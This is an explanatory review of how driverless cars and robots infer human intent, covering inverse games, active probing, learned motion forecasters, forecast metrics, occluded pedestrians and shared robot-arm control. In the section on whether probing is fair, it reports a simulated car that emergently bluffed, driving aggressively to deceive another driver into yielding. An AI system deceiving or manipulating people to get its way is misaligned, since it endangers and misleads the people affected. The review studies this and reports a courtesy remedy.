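Liu and colleagues moved most of this work to a training stage. They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress data into a few numbers and rebuild the data from them. The first network, the encoder, takes the last 15 observations of the cars' positions and headings and produces a bell-shaped probability distribution over 16 abstract numbers. The second network, the decoder, converts a random sample from this distribution into a goal for the other driver. A game solver then computes the trajectories that would follow from that goal, whereas an ordinary decoder would rebuild the data directly.

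Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt trajectories match the observed ones and to keep the encoder's distribution as close as possible to a standard bell curve. The second aim keeps the program from becoming overconfident. When the observations reveal little about the goal, a narrower distribution would not improve the match, so the distribution stays wide and its samples cover all the goals that were common in training. The training data does not need labels for the drivers' real goals, because the game solver links goals to motion.

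The training data came from 560 simulated encounters, and training took 14 hours. Afterwards, the program can infer a goal without solving any games. It runs the encoder once, then draws and decodes 1,000 samples, all in about 7 milliseconds. (The planner still has to solve a game to choose the robot's own trajectory.)

In a second test, with two cars in a single lane, the program had to infer the rear driver's desired speed. When the front car was faster, the rear driver could travel at that speed, and the posterior was narrow and correct. When the front car held the rear driver up, the posterior stayed wide, with two peaks, close to the prior. This is the right result, because a driver stuck behind a slow car shows little about how fast they want to go. A program that ignored the front car would have inferred that the rear driver preferred to drive slowly.

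### Collisions at a simulated junction

The main experiment had 1,500 trials of the encounter with the oncoming driver, who turned left or went straight on with equal probability. The robot's starting point varied, so either car could reach the junction first. Liu and colleagues compared five ways of dealing with the unknown goal, and added a sixth planner that knew the goal. They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did under the sixth planner, so some "collisions" may not have involved contact.

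| How the robot handled the driver's goal | Driver turns left and goes first | Driver turns left, robot goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Planned for the whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Used the most probable goal in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Fixed guess from the learned prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

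The widest gap, 0–1% against 16–18%, occurred only in the hardest setting, where the driver turned left and arrived first, so the robot had to give way. When the robot arrived first, it could usually pass safely even with a poor estimate. When the driver went straight, there was little danger, and planning for the whole posterior made the robot slightly too cautious in a few trials.

The percentages for the hardest setting would all fit a group of 129 trials, which would mean one collision for the second planner and 21 to 23 for each of the last three. That difference is large, but a planner with no collisions in 129 trials could still have a true collision rate of about 2%.

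The planner in the second row of the table acted on a single goal, as the maximum-likelihood planners did, but it had at most one-twentieth of their collisions in the hardest setting. Most of the safety gain there seems to have come from combining the observations with a good prior, and keeping the whole posterior distribution added a little more. Keeping the whole distribution helped more when the robot arrived first. When the robot acted on only the most probable goal, both cars sometimes accelerated into the junction together and then both braked. This did not happen when the robot planned for the whole posterior.

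The learned prior was also unusually good, because the drivers' goals came from the same distribution in training and testing. At a real junction, the share of drivers turning left might change when a school closes for the day, and a prior learned in the morning would then be wrong.

*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a camera image of the other vehicle to the same approach. The image can help when the vehicle has just appeared and the robot has not yet seen it move. In the first test, color stood in for turn signals, with blue cars always turning left and red cars always going straight. In the hardest setting, the collision rate was 0.0% with the image and 1.57% without it.

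In a second test, colour did not help predict turns, but one vehicle in five was a truck, and a height limit stopped trucks from turning left. For cars that turned left, the collision rate was 0.58% with the image and 1.73% without it. These rates are consistent with one and three collisions in 173 trials, so the difference could easily be luck. Seeing that a vehicle is a car only raises the probability of a left turn from 0.4 to 0.5. The image more clearly improved comfort. A robot that recognised a truck could drive straight past it, while one without the image steered away until the truck had gone by.

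### Do real drivers play equilibria?

These opponents were all simulated, and they chose their actions by solving the same kind of game the robot used to interpret them. The collision rates therefore show how well the method works against drivers who behave as the game predicts. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* points out that game-theoretic models assume people rationally maximise their own utility. Real drivers may misjudge a gap, act out of habit, or not see the other car.

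Inference can fail when other agents depart even slightly from the assumed behaviour. In *Enabling Courteous Vehicle Interactions through Game-based and Dynamics-aware Intent Inference*, Wang, Ren and colleagues simulated two cars at a junction and gave them planning rules slightly different from those the inference program assumed. As a result, the program sometimes gave the true type a probability of zero. At other times it eliminated every type on its list and had to start again with equal probabilities.

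However, some evidence supports modeling the interaction as a game. Liu and colleagues cite two forecasting systems from 2023 in which adding a game-solving layer to a neural network improved predictions on recordings of real people. People avoid collisions and expect others to avoid them, which a game can represent but a model of each driver in isolation cannot. The assumption that both drivers will settle on the same equilibrium is weaker, because the narrow crossing has two equally good ones. Jain and colleagues suggest replacing the Nash equilibrium with a version that allows for imperfect rationality, much as the Boltzmann-rational model does for a single agent, but they leave that for later work.

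### How selfish is the other driver?

Two drivers with the same goal can treat a merging car quite differently, because one cares more than the other about holding people up. Social value orientation is a number that expresses how much weight an agent gives to others' welfare compared with its own. The usual version is an angle, φ (phi), and the agent minimises

cos φ × own cost + sin φ × other agent's cost

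At 0 degrees, only the agent's own cost counts. At 45 degrees, the two costs count equally, and at 90 degrees, only the other agent's cost counts.

Suppose that letting a car in from a slip road lowers a motorway driver's reward by 2 and raises the merging car's by 5. The driver will let it in if 2 cos φ is less than 5 sin φ, which is true when φ is above about 22 degrees. If making room would lower the driver's reward by 5 and raise the other car's by only 2, the threshold is about 68 degrees. A robot that sees a driver make room in the first case but not in the second can therefore infer that φ is between about 22 and 68 degrees. If nobody needs to merge, the robot can't learn anything about φ from the driver's behaviour.

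In *Game-Theoretic Intention-Aware Planning For Autonomous Vehicles*, Seferlis (2023) treated φ as the unknown parameter of a game and updated a belief about it from the other vehicles' motion. In simulations of motorway merging and of a junction without signals, the first estimates of φ were typically off by 10 to 40 degrees. Updating brought the average error in the predicted trajectories close to zero, lower than for methods that ignored the uncertainty. Again, the simulated drivers followed the model, but a real driver might be generous to a bus and ruthless towards a driverless car, so no single angle would describe them.

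### What the other driver expects

In the inverse games described so far, the robot knows its own goal, and the solution assumes that the other driver knows it too. In reality, each is guessing about the other, which Wang and colleagues call double-blindness. Their program jointly infers the other driver's character and what that driver thinks the robot's character is.

In the game, each car's cost is a safety term plus a weighted term for failing to get across. The weight is 1 for a cautious driver and 1,000 for an aggressive one, who will tolerate contact. The table gives the equilibria at the first step, with accelerations on a scale from −2 (hardest braking) to 3.

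| Robot's character, as the driver sees it | Driver's real character | Equilibrium accelerations (robot, driver) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | (3, −1) or (−1, 3) |
| Cautious | Aggressive | (−1, 3) |
| Aggressive | Cautious | (3, −1) |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | (3, 0) or (0, 3) |

Suppose the robot is cautious, the driver is aggressive, and the robot sees the driver approach at a steady speed (an acceleration of 0). If the robot assumes that the driver knows it is cautious, it considers only the first two rows. The closest value to 0 in those rows is −1, which appears only for a cautious driver, so the robot wrongly concludes that the driver will give way. If the robot allows that the driver may have misjudged it, it also considers the last row, where an aggressive driver holding a steady speed matches exactly.

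In the simulation, the robot that made the first assumption alternated between accelerating and braking until it had to give way after 17 steps, or 0.85 seconds. The robot that allowed for a misunderstanding slowed down at once and stopped short of the crossing.

Across 50 simulated encounters between two cautious cars, joint inference gave the driver's true character an average probability of 73%, compared with 53% without it (p = 0.03). None of the other three pairings of characters showed a statistically significant difference, and one result at that level in four comparisons is fairly weak evidence. The pattern makes sense, though, because an aggressive driver rushes through regardless of what the robot seems to be doing, and an aggressive robot forces a cautious driver to give way. In both cases, the driver's character shows even without joint inference.

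The robot also needs to know what the other vehicle can physically do. In another simulation, the second vehicle could accelerate and brake only a tenth as hard as the robot assumed. The second vehicle was accelerating as hard as it could, but the robot mistook this weak acceleration for a sign that the vehicle was about to brake, and the two collided.

The driver may also wonder what the robot expects, which leads to the endless chain of guesses that Harsanyi set out to avoid. The interactive POMDP is a general framework that models this chain directly. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of the world, so it plans using a belief about that state. As *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) explains, the interactive version extends this belief to cover the other agents, including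 their preferences, abilities and beliefs. The robot then works out its best action given its current belief, so it doesn't need to assume that everyone has settled on an equilibrium, or to pick one when there are several.

These nested beliefs, however, require a lot of computation. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes the usual remedy, cutting the nesting off at a fixed depth, and approximates the beliefs with random samples. Even a shallow nesting requires a lot of planning. If a robot considers ten models of a driver, it has to work out how each would plan. If each of those drivers considers ten models of the robot, that makes 100 planning problems, and another level makes 1,000.

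*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the computation by predicting the other agent's actions as though that agent could see the full state of the world. Prediction time then grows only linearly with the depth of reasoning and the length of the plan. The approximation works well when the other agent has good sensors and precise control, but less well for a driver who hasn't noticed the robot, when a correct prediction may matter most.

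### Acting to find out

If people react to a robot, the robot can use their reactions as evidence. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had a driverless car plan actions to test the driving style of a driver beside it, such as nudging into that driver's lane. In simulations and in a study with human participants, these actions gave significantly better estimates of driving style than passive observation.

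Timid and aggressive drivers behave much the same while cruising beside a robot car, but the robot can tell them apart by nudging toward them and watching how they react. Suppose a timid driver brakes at a nudge with probability 0.8 and an aggressive one with probability 0.2. Starting from even odds, a single nudge leaves the robot 80% confident that the driver is timid if the driver brakes, or aggressive if not.

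Control engineers have long studied this problem under the name of dual control, because each action both moves the system towards the goal and reveals something about the system. One way to plan for both effects is to give the robot an explicit bonus for gaining information. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, took the implicit approach, in which the plan accounts for the information the robot will gain later. The robot then probes only if the expected information would improve its later decisions enough to justify the probe.

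Suppose a car could move into a gap in front of another driver, who is equally likely to give way or hold firm. Moving in carries a penalty of 20 if the driver holds firm and none otherwise, so the expected penalty is 10. Waiting for the next gap carries a penalty of 6. The car can also nudge toward the gap before deciding, for a penalty of 1. A driver who would give way brakes in response with probability 0.9, and one who would hold firm brakes with probability 0.1. If the driver brakes, the probability that they would hold firm falls to 0.1, so moving in has an expected penalty of only 2. If the driver doesn't brake, the car waits, for a penalty of 6. The two responses are equally likely, so nudging first has an expected penalty of 1 + (2 + 6)/2 = 5, which is better than simply waiting.

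If the penalty for a failed merge is 200 instead of 20, moving in has an expected penalty of 20 even after the driver brakes. The car would then wait whatever the driver did, so the nudge would be pointless. A car given a large enough bonus for gathering information would nudge anyway.

### Probing in a kitchen and in hide-and-seek

Ghose and colleagues, whose robot looks for critical decision points, tested it against a version of Sadigh and colleagues' information-gathering method that they had adapted to cooking. In their simulated kitchen, a person and a robot took turns to make one of 30 dishes, which needed 18.7 steps on average. The pair took an average of 0.70 extra steps with Ghose and colleagues' method, 7.02 with the adapted information-gathering method, and 11.0 with a method that inferred the goal without trying to get the person to reveal it.

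The information-gathering robot tended to take steps that were too specific, such as fetching an onion when the person was making a smoothie. Ghose and colleagues' robot preferred steps that many dishes share. If the dish could be a salad or a stew, the robot finished collecting the ingredients common to both. The person then had to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which revealed the dish. This kind of probe wastes little effort because the ingredients would be needed anyway.

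The robot's success also depended on the rules of the task. Neither partner could skip a turn, so once the robot had used up the shared steps, the person had to take one that revealed their intent. In a real kitchen, the person could wait to see what the robot did. The robot also had to remember the earlier steps. A version that judged each state without regard to them took 9.46 extra steps, because it combined items that no recipe used together, such as a glass and salt.

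In hide-and-seek, a robot seeker had to work out which of several routes a hider was following. The hider fled whenever it saw the seeker, then returned to its route. A seeker that only chased the hider kept triggering these escapes and learned little about the route, because it mostly saw the hider reacting to it. The better strategy was to appear once, so that the hider fled towards a critical decision point, then get out of sight and watch which way the hider went.

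With real robots, this seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. The chasing seeker took 24 steps longer, and one that explored at random took 39 longer. However, a researcher drove the hider along a set route, and a researcher also played the cook in the trials with a real robot. The method also assumes that people act rationally, make no mistakes and never change their goal. The results show that probing can work when these conditions hold, but not how an ordinary person would respond to it.

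### Is probing safe, and is it fair?

Fetching a shared ingredient does no harm if the robot has guessed wrong, but nudging into someone's lane might. The driver could swerve into another vehicle, or might be looking at a phone and not react at all. Implicit dual control takes such dangers into account only if the planner's model includes them, and the model of the driver is the very thing the car is unsure about. (A safety filter that takes the robot's belief into account can rule out some probes before the car tries them.)

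Probing can also turn into manipulation. Wang and colleagues tested a car that planned around how its own actions would affect the other driver. Although the car was cautious, it drove as if it were aggressive, so the other driver became certain that it was and gave way. This bluff emerged without being programmed directly, because the car optimised its own objective and could predict how the driver would respond.

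To fix this, they added a courtesy term to the car's cost function. The term measures how much worse off the other driver is than if the car had behaved in that driver's favour. With a weight of 1 on courtesy, the car still tried to push through and gave way only when it had to. With a weight of 10, it did what it predicted the driver would prefer. They counted only favours that were also reasonable for the car. Without this restriction, a car much closer to the junction stopped for one further away, which the other driver would not have expected.

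Courtesy limits the inconvenience to the other driver, but it does not prevent deception. A car that nudges over with no plan to change lanes misleads the other driver, even though the nudge may barely inconvenience them. The kitchen robot did not need to mislead anyone, because the steps it took really helped make the meal. Designers can often choose this kind of probe. For example, a car can slow down a little earlier than necessary to see whether a pedestrian starts to cross, provided it is really prepared to stop.

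Repeated probing might also change how people behave. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found that active probing had benefits over passive learning in driving simulations. It assumed that the way a human responds stays fixed, but suggested that later work drop this assumption. If driverless cars often nudged and then backed off, drivers could learn to ignore the nudges, and the cars would get less information from them each year. If a guard robot probes a suspected attacker at a checkpoint, the suspect has an even stronger reason to choose their response carefully.

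*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends probing to several people at once, where one person may be reacting to another's response rather than to the robot. A similar difficulty arises inside a car. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) argues that a vehicle that questions, warns and advises its driver helps shape the behaviour it observes, so whether established findings on driver attention still apply depends partly on how the vehicle obtained its observations. For example, a driver who looks up because the car has just chimed may not have been watching the road beforehand.

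## How do driverless cars and robots beside people predict intent in practice?

Most published driving systems use a neural network that learns from recorded traffic how people tend to move. They don't update an explicit list of driver types or solve a game for each driver, and their output reflects intent only indirectly. Robots that work beside people more often keep an explicit belief over goals, partly because a workbench has only a few things to reach for and good recordings of people working with robots are scarce.

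### One cyclist, from sensor to steering

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of labour in a driverless car between perception, prediction and planning. Suppose a cyclist is riding near the kerb ahead of the car, close to a junction. Perception turns the sensor signals into a box with a position, heading, speed and class label, here "cyclist". Prediction uses the recent history of all nearby boxes, a map and the traffic lights to produce several possible trajectories for the cyclist, each with a probability. Planning then picks a path for the car that keeps clear of those trajectories.

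Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a technical report from Waymo, explain how one such predictor works. It takes five seconds of history and forecasts the next eleven seconds for eight road users together. The network handles movement much as a language model handles text. Each small displacement is a "token" from a fixed vocabulary, and the network gives a probability to every possible next token for each road user:

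P(future | scene) = Π P(next move of one road user | everyone's earlier moves, scene)

The product (Π) runs over all time steps and road users. At each time step, the program samples a move for each road user and adds these moves to the history, which it uses to sample the next moves. A simulated cyclist can therefore slow down for a simulated car that has just pulled out, but road users don't react to each other within a single time step.

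Each run gives one possible future. The program makes 64 runs and groups them into 12 representative trajectories. If the cyclist rides straight on in 40 runs, turns across the car's path in 16 and stops in 8, the three manoeuvres have probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

How the car uses these numbers depends on its planner. Bouzidi and colleagues tested two kinds. One uses only the most probable trajectory of each road user and relies on frequent replanning to correct its mistakes, so it would plan as if the cyclist were certain to ride straight on. The other prepares several plans that each avoid some of the possible trajectories but all begin with the same few moves, so the car can wait to choose between them until the cyclist's intent is clearer.

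Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a deployed system with the same stages inside one large trained model. One part combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into objects. Another interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A third predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer checks those trajectories. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also lists "agent predictions" among the model's outputs, so the system still produces forecasts of other people as a separate output. Waymo's description gives no error figures for these forecasts, and the published figures come from research models.

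### Where the types went

A Bayes filter forecasts by taking a weighted sum over its types:

P(trajectory) = Σ b(θ) × P(trajectory | θ)

The output of a learned predictor has the same form, with "modes" in place of the types and the probability the network assigns to each mode in place of the belief b(θ). Each mode is a distinct trajectory with some spread around it.

An engineer wrote down the filter's types, prior and likelihood model, and can trace why the belief in "crosser" rose. The network instead learned all of this together from data, and none of its outputs identifies what the cyclist wants. A mode describes a path, so a cyclist who stops to answer a phone and one who stops to let the car go by can end up in the same mode. Hoffman and colleagues similarly write that neural networks can capture more complicated patterns and are more accurate than basic Bayesian models, but need a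 lot of good data and are hard or impossible to interpret.

A filter also carries its belief forward, whereas a predictor of this kind recomputes its modes from a short window of recent motion. The window is one second on Waymo's public benchmark, according to *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). A pedestrian who has stood at the kerb for forty seconds looks the same in that window as one who arrived two seconds ago, although the first is more likely to accept a short gap in traffic. Recomputing the modes each time also means that the most probable one can flip back and forth between updates. Bouzidi and colleagues found that consistency between successive forecasts matters for driving. Prediction competitions do not measure it, because they require only one forecast per scene.

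The class label is the only type that engineers still name. In a strictly modular system, perception assigns this label before prediction begins, so if it labels somebody pushing a bicycle across the road a "cyclist", the predictor will forecast the movement of someone riding. Waymo's model passes both labelled objects and learned numerical codes between its parts. In principle, the codes can carry some of the uncertainty about a label into the forecast.

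### Scoring a forecast

The commonest measure of accuracy is average displacement error (ADE), the distance between the forecast and the real position, averaged over all the future time steps. Final displacement error is the same distance at the last step only. Because a cyclist at a junction has several plausible futures, benchmarks let a predictor make K guesses, commonly six, and score only the one closest to what happened:

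minADE = the smallest ADE among the K guesses

The miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the K guesses came close enough to the real position at a given time. Waymo's benchmark allows a larger error for faster road users and for times further ahead.

Suppose the cyclist in the example turns across the car's path, and the "turn" guess is off by 0.5 metres on average, the "straight on" guess by 6 metres and the "stop" guess by 5 metres. The minADE is 0.5 metres, which is excellent, and the prediction doesn't count as a miss. But the predictor gave the turn a probability of only 0.25, and a planner that used the most probable trajectory would have driven into the cyclist's path. Weighting each error by its probability gives 0.625 × 6 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 5, or 4.5 metres. Baniodeh and colleagues report a weighted error of this kind alongside minADE. Some benchmarks also use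 mean average precision, which takes the predictor's confidence into account.

*Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) illustrates the current standard. On Waymo's 2025 benchmark for interacting road users, its model had a minADE of 0.77 metres and a miss rate of 38%, compared with 1.91 metres and 78% for a simple baseline. Even so, in more than a third of cases none of the model's guesses was close enough. The best predictors often score almost the same on leaderboards. Bouzidi and colleagues noted in 2025 that only 8 centimetres separated the top 20 entries on Waymo's.

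### When the scene stops matching the recording

What other people do depends partly on the forecast, because the car acts on it, but a recording fixes both the car's actions and everyone else's. If a human driver slowed down near the junction and the cyclist then turned in front of the car, a predictor that expected the cyclist to go straight on would score badly on the recording. But if that predictor had been guiding the car, the car would have kept its speed, and the cyclist might have looked round and waited.

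Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, call this the dynamics gap. They connected ten predictors, from a constant-speed rule to large neural networks, to two planners in a simulator where the other traffic reacted. In this kind of closed-loop test, the car's actions change what it sees next, whereas an open-loop test scores forecasts against a recording. How safely, quickly and smoothly the car drove correlated strongly with forecast accuracy measured during the simulated drives, but not strongly with accuracy on recordings. Computing time also mattered, since an accurate forecast is of little use if it arrives late.

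Other road users' reactions to the car only partly explain why a more accurate predictor does not always give better driving. Bouzidi and colleagues found the same mismatch when they replayed the other road users exactly as recorded, so that nobody reacted to the car. In some cases, driving was as good or better with a network that had up to 86% fewer parameters than the full version.

Even perfect forecasts may not help. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, gave several planners the true future movements of everyone nearby, and they drove no better. At one simulated junction, a planner with perfect forecasts hit a pedestrian whom it had avoided when using its own inaccurate ones. Distelzweig and colleagues concluded that these planners made poor use of forecasts and considered too few sensible manoeuvres. Their own planner generated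 a wider range of manoeuvres, used forecasts mainly to reject the ones that would cause a collision, and did much better in difficult scenes. (The pedestrians in that simulator follow their recorded paths even when the cars react, so they will walk into a car that a real person would have let pass.)

The same gap appears when the score measures the car's own planned path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving models. The rank correlation between path error and simulated driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. With only seven models, that is indistinguishable from no relationship. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), one model's plans were closer to the human driver's path in runs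 that ended in a collision (median distance 1.2 metres) than in runs it completed (2.0 metres).

In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a score that checked each planned path for collisions, departures from the road and lack of progress did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. The model that scored best on avoiding collisions came only fifth in the driving test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, because the test penalised cars for driving too slowly.

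However, some evidence links lower forecast error to fewer driving failures. Baniodeh and colleagues trained increasingly large models of the same design on a dataset of 447,000 hours of driving, and found that failures in closed-loop simulation fell along with forecast errors. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar trend in another simulator as training data increased, although the gains for models that imitate human drivers levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

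These results are compatible with the others. Enlarging one design can improve both scores, while comparisons between designs also reflect differences in how they plan and how fast they run. Baniodeh and colleagues also define failure in a way that makes the two scores more similar. A simulated drive fails if the car causes a collision, travels much further than the human driver did, or travels much less far. Two of these three criteria therefore measure resemblance to the recorded driver, much as forecast error does.

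A better test has to let the scene change. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can rerun a recorded drive along a different route or with other road users behaving differently. The results will be reliable only to the extent that the simulated people respond to an unfamiliar manoeuvre as real people would.

### The pedestrian behind the bus

All these predictors work only for people who are already being tracked. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked bus has no bounding box or motion history, so the car has to estimate how likely it is that someone is there.

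Suppose this belief starts at 0.2. While the bus hides all the space behind it, the car will see nobody whether or not a pedestrian is there, so the belief should stay at 0.2. Once the car can see half of that space, a pedestrian there would still be hidden with probability 0.5. If the car sees nobody, the belief falls to (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.11.

A program can easily rule out a hidden pedestrian too soon. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) represents the belief about a hidden pedestrian as a set of weighted guesses about where the pedestrian might be and how they might move. If the program let an imagined pedestrian walk out from behind the obstacle, and the car then detected nobody in the road, the program marked that guess as wrong. In one demonstration, the belief that someone was there fell to zero while the car's view was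 still blocked, and the car sped up and hit the pedestrian. The paper's remedy returns each imagined pedestrian to the starting point for as long as the car cannot see that spot.

They tested the method in simulation, with a car approaching a 10-metre-long obstacle at 36 km/h. They did about 120 runs with each of five kinds of pedestrian. One kind rushed out when the car was 10 to 15 metres away, another stopped abruptly in the road, and a third kept hesitating. Any approach within a metre counted as a collision.

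| Starting belief that someone is there | Collisions, all five kinds | Sudden appearance | Sudden stop | Hesitant | Average time to pass safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100% | 95.8% | 39.2% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 46.7% | 30.8% | 3.3% | 7.1 s |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 0% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 8.7 s |

For the hesitant pedestrian, a starting belief of 0.2 was enough, and raising it to 0.8 brought no further gain. For the pedestrian who rushed out, the car needed a much higher starting belief because it had to be driving slowly beforehand.

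The first row probably exaggerates the effect of a low belief, because a belief of zero can never rise. But the large fall from 29.3% to 5.3% does not have this problem.

A more serious limitation is that every scenario had a pedestrian in it, so a high starting belief was always right and its only drawback was a delay of a couple of seconds. On a real street, most parked buses don't hide someone about to run out, and a car that started with a belief of 0.8 at each one would drive very slowly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that interprets images could set the starting belief from the scene, such as by raising it for a bus that has stopped at a crossing.

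Chen and colleagues also varied how the car's planning program modelled pedestrians. The program can make some of its imagined pedestrians surge forward, turn back or freeze. With the starting belief fixed at 0.8, the car collided in 9.5% of runs when no imagined pedestrians behaved this way, and in 2.3% when 80% of them did. A car that always slowed to a fixed speed near the obstacle collided in 41.3% of runs. The researchers acknowledge that they compared few alternatives and that the simulations were idealised.

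### Sharing control of a robot arm

In assisted teleoperation, a person steers a robot arm and the robot helps finish the movement. The person may have a disability that limits them to a simple joystick, or may be working from another room. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the robot mainly has to infer the goal behind imperfect commands, and seldom needs to predict how the person's body will move. Some systems choose the likely goal from a list of objects. Others spread the probability over everywhere the arm can reach, which helps when someone wants to put a cup down on an empty part of a table.

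One simple way to assist is to make the arm's velocity a weighted average of the person's command and a movement towards the most probable object. The robot's movement gets more weight as the robot becomes more certain which object the person wants. The person's next command is then partly a response to the robot, just as other drivers react to a driverless car. If the arm drifts towards the wrong cup, the person may push the joystick the other way harder than if the arm had stayed still.

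A robot that works beside someone at a bench gets no commands, so it must rely on the movement of the person's hand. Hoffman and colleagues describe systems that compare this movement with what they expect for each possible target, based on recorded demonstrations. In a handover, the robot must also estimate where the two hands will meet.

The robot has little time to infer which part a person is reaching for. Suppose two parts lie 10 centimetres apart and the hand moves in a straight line towards one of them. The gap between the paths to the two parts grows in proportion to the distance the hand has covered. If a hand normally strays up to 2 centimetres from its path, the robot can't reliably tell the targets apart until the paths are 4 centimetres apart, which happens 40% of the way there. If the reach lasts one second at a steady speed, the robot has 0.6 seconds left to respond.

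Table tennis leaves a robot even less time. In 2013, Wang, Mülling and colleagues built a robot that inferred from its human opponent's movements where they meant to send the ball, which gave the robot longer to prepare its stroke. Their program combined the two approaches by learning from recordings how people move when they aim at each target, then applying Bayes' theorem to infer the target from a new movement. Unlike a colleague at a workbench, an opponent may disguise a shot.

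### People who change their minds

A filter that allows for changes of goal must also determine which of the person's earlier actions still count after a switch. For example, someone who switches from making a smoothie to making a parfait still needs the fruit but not the blender.

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having the robot keep up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which fits at least one recipe. The robot adds every new action to all the subsets. If none of them still fits a recipe, it concludes that the person has changed goals. It then discards old actions, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the rest fit a recipe together with the new action. Fetching fruit tends to be kept because many recipes need it. As in the kitchen experiments on critical decision points, the robot then favours steps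 that many of the remaining recipes share, to get the person to reveal the new goal.

They tested the method on simulated cooks, using all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, with an average of 28.7 steps per pair. Some cooks kept to one goal, some switched once, and some switched once with a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. The measures included how soon the robot guessed the new goal, when it made its last wrong guess, and how many extra steps the pair took. The method did better than the recursive filter of Jain and Argall when the cook switched goals. When the cook kept to one goal, both methods stopped making wrong guesses at about the same point, roughly halfway through.

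The comparison doesn't show which part of the method produced the improvement, because the new robot both kept track of relevant past actions and acted to reveal the person's goal, while the filter only observed. There were also no outside participants. In the single demonstration with a physical robot, one of the researchers switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. The new method detected the change soon after the yoghurt went into a glass instead of the blender, and the filter detected it only at the last step. The method also assumes that people and robots take turns and never repeat an action, and the robot needed two to five seconds to choose each step.

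### When someone takes hold of the arm

When a person corrects a moving robot, the timing of the correction is also evidence of what the person wants. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a block towards a red hole. Someone who wants it there has little reason to interfere, but someone who wants it in the blue hole will probably step in once the arm is clearly heading the wrong way. The robot can therefore use the time of the correction as an observation in Bayes' rule, with a likelihood that depends on the person's goal and the path the arm was following.

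*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested this idea on recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm. Each person watched the arm try to put 64 blocks into matching holes and could take hold of the arm at any time. The participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following planned paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. The recordings contained 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

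The researchers compared three ways of inferring the goal: from the timing alone, from where the person grasped the arm and which way they first pushed it, and from all of these together. They measured how far each method's probability distribution was from the distribution of positions where the block would have dropped into the hole. For corrections made in the first 90% of the arm's movement, the combination was more accurate than either source alone. When they included the last corrections, the combination was less accurate than the grasp and push alone. Timing also added nothing once the robot knew where the person had let go, because people usually let go very close to the hole.

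Timing is therefore useful mainly at the start of an early correction, when the robot could still help with the rest of the movement. Many participants waited to correct the arm until it had almost finished, which limits how often the robot could help in this way.

The same recordings provide a test of the Boltzmann-rational model. One program predicted when people would step in using only that model's measure of the path's efficiency. Another also used features such as the arm's direction, its smoothness and how clearly its motion revealed its goal. The second program better predicted whether and when people would correct the arm, particularly late in the movement, so people seem to judge more than wasted distance. All of this analysis came after the sessions. If the arm responded to the first touch, people might step in at different times, and the timing model would then need new data.

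## How can a robot act safely while it is unsure of intent?

A robot that is unsure what a person will do can plan on its predictions, or it can guard against the worst thing the person could physically do. A robot that guards against the worst from everybody will hardly move in a crowd, even though people usually make room for each other. But a prediction can fail just when it matters, while a guarantee that covers every possible action holds whatever the person intends. Some recent methods try to keep the guarantee while using the robot's belief about the person's intent to make the worst case less extreme.

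### Why cautious robots freeze

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes pointless detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

The obvious reason a robot might find no safe path through a crowd is that its forecasts become less certain the further ahead it looks. Suppose its forecast of each person's position could be wrong by up to half a metre for every second ahead. Four seconds ahead, each person could be anywhere in a circle 4 metres across, and in a busy cafeteria those circles cover the floor.

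Better forecasts would shrink the circles, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that this isn't enough if the robot predicts people as though they won't respond to it. Even if the robot knows exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there, two people approaching shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so it has to go round them, even if they would have moved apart to let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot trying to get out of people's way hit a wall.

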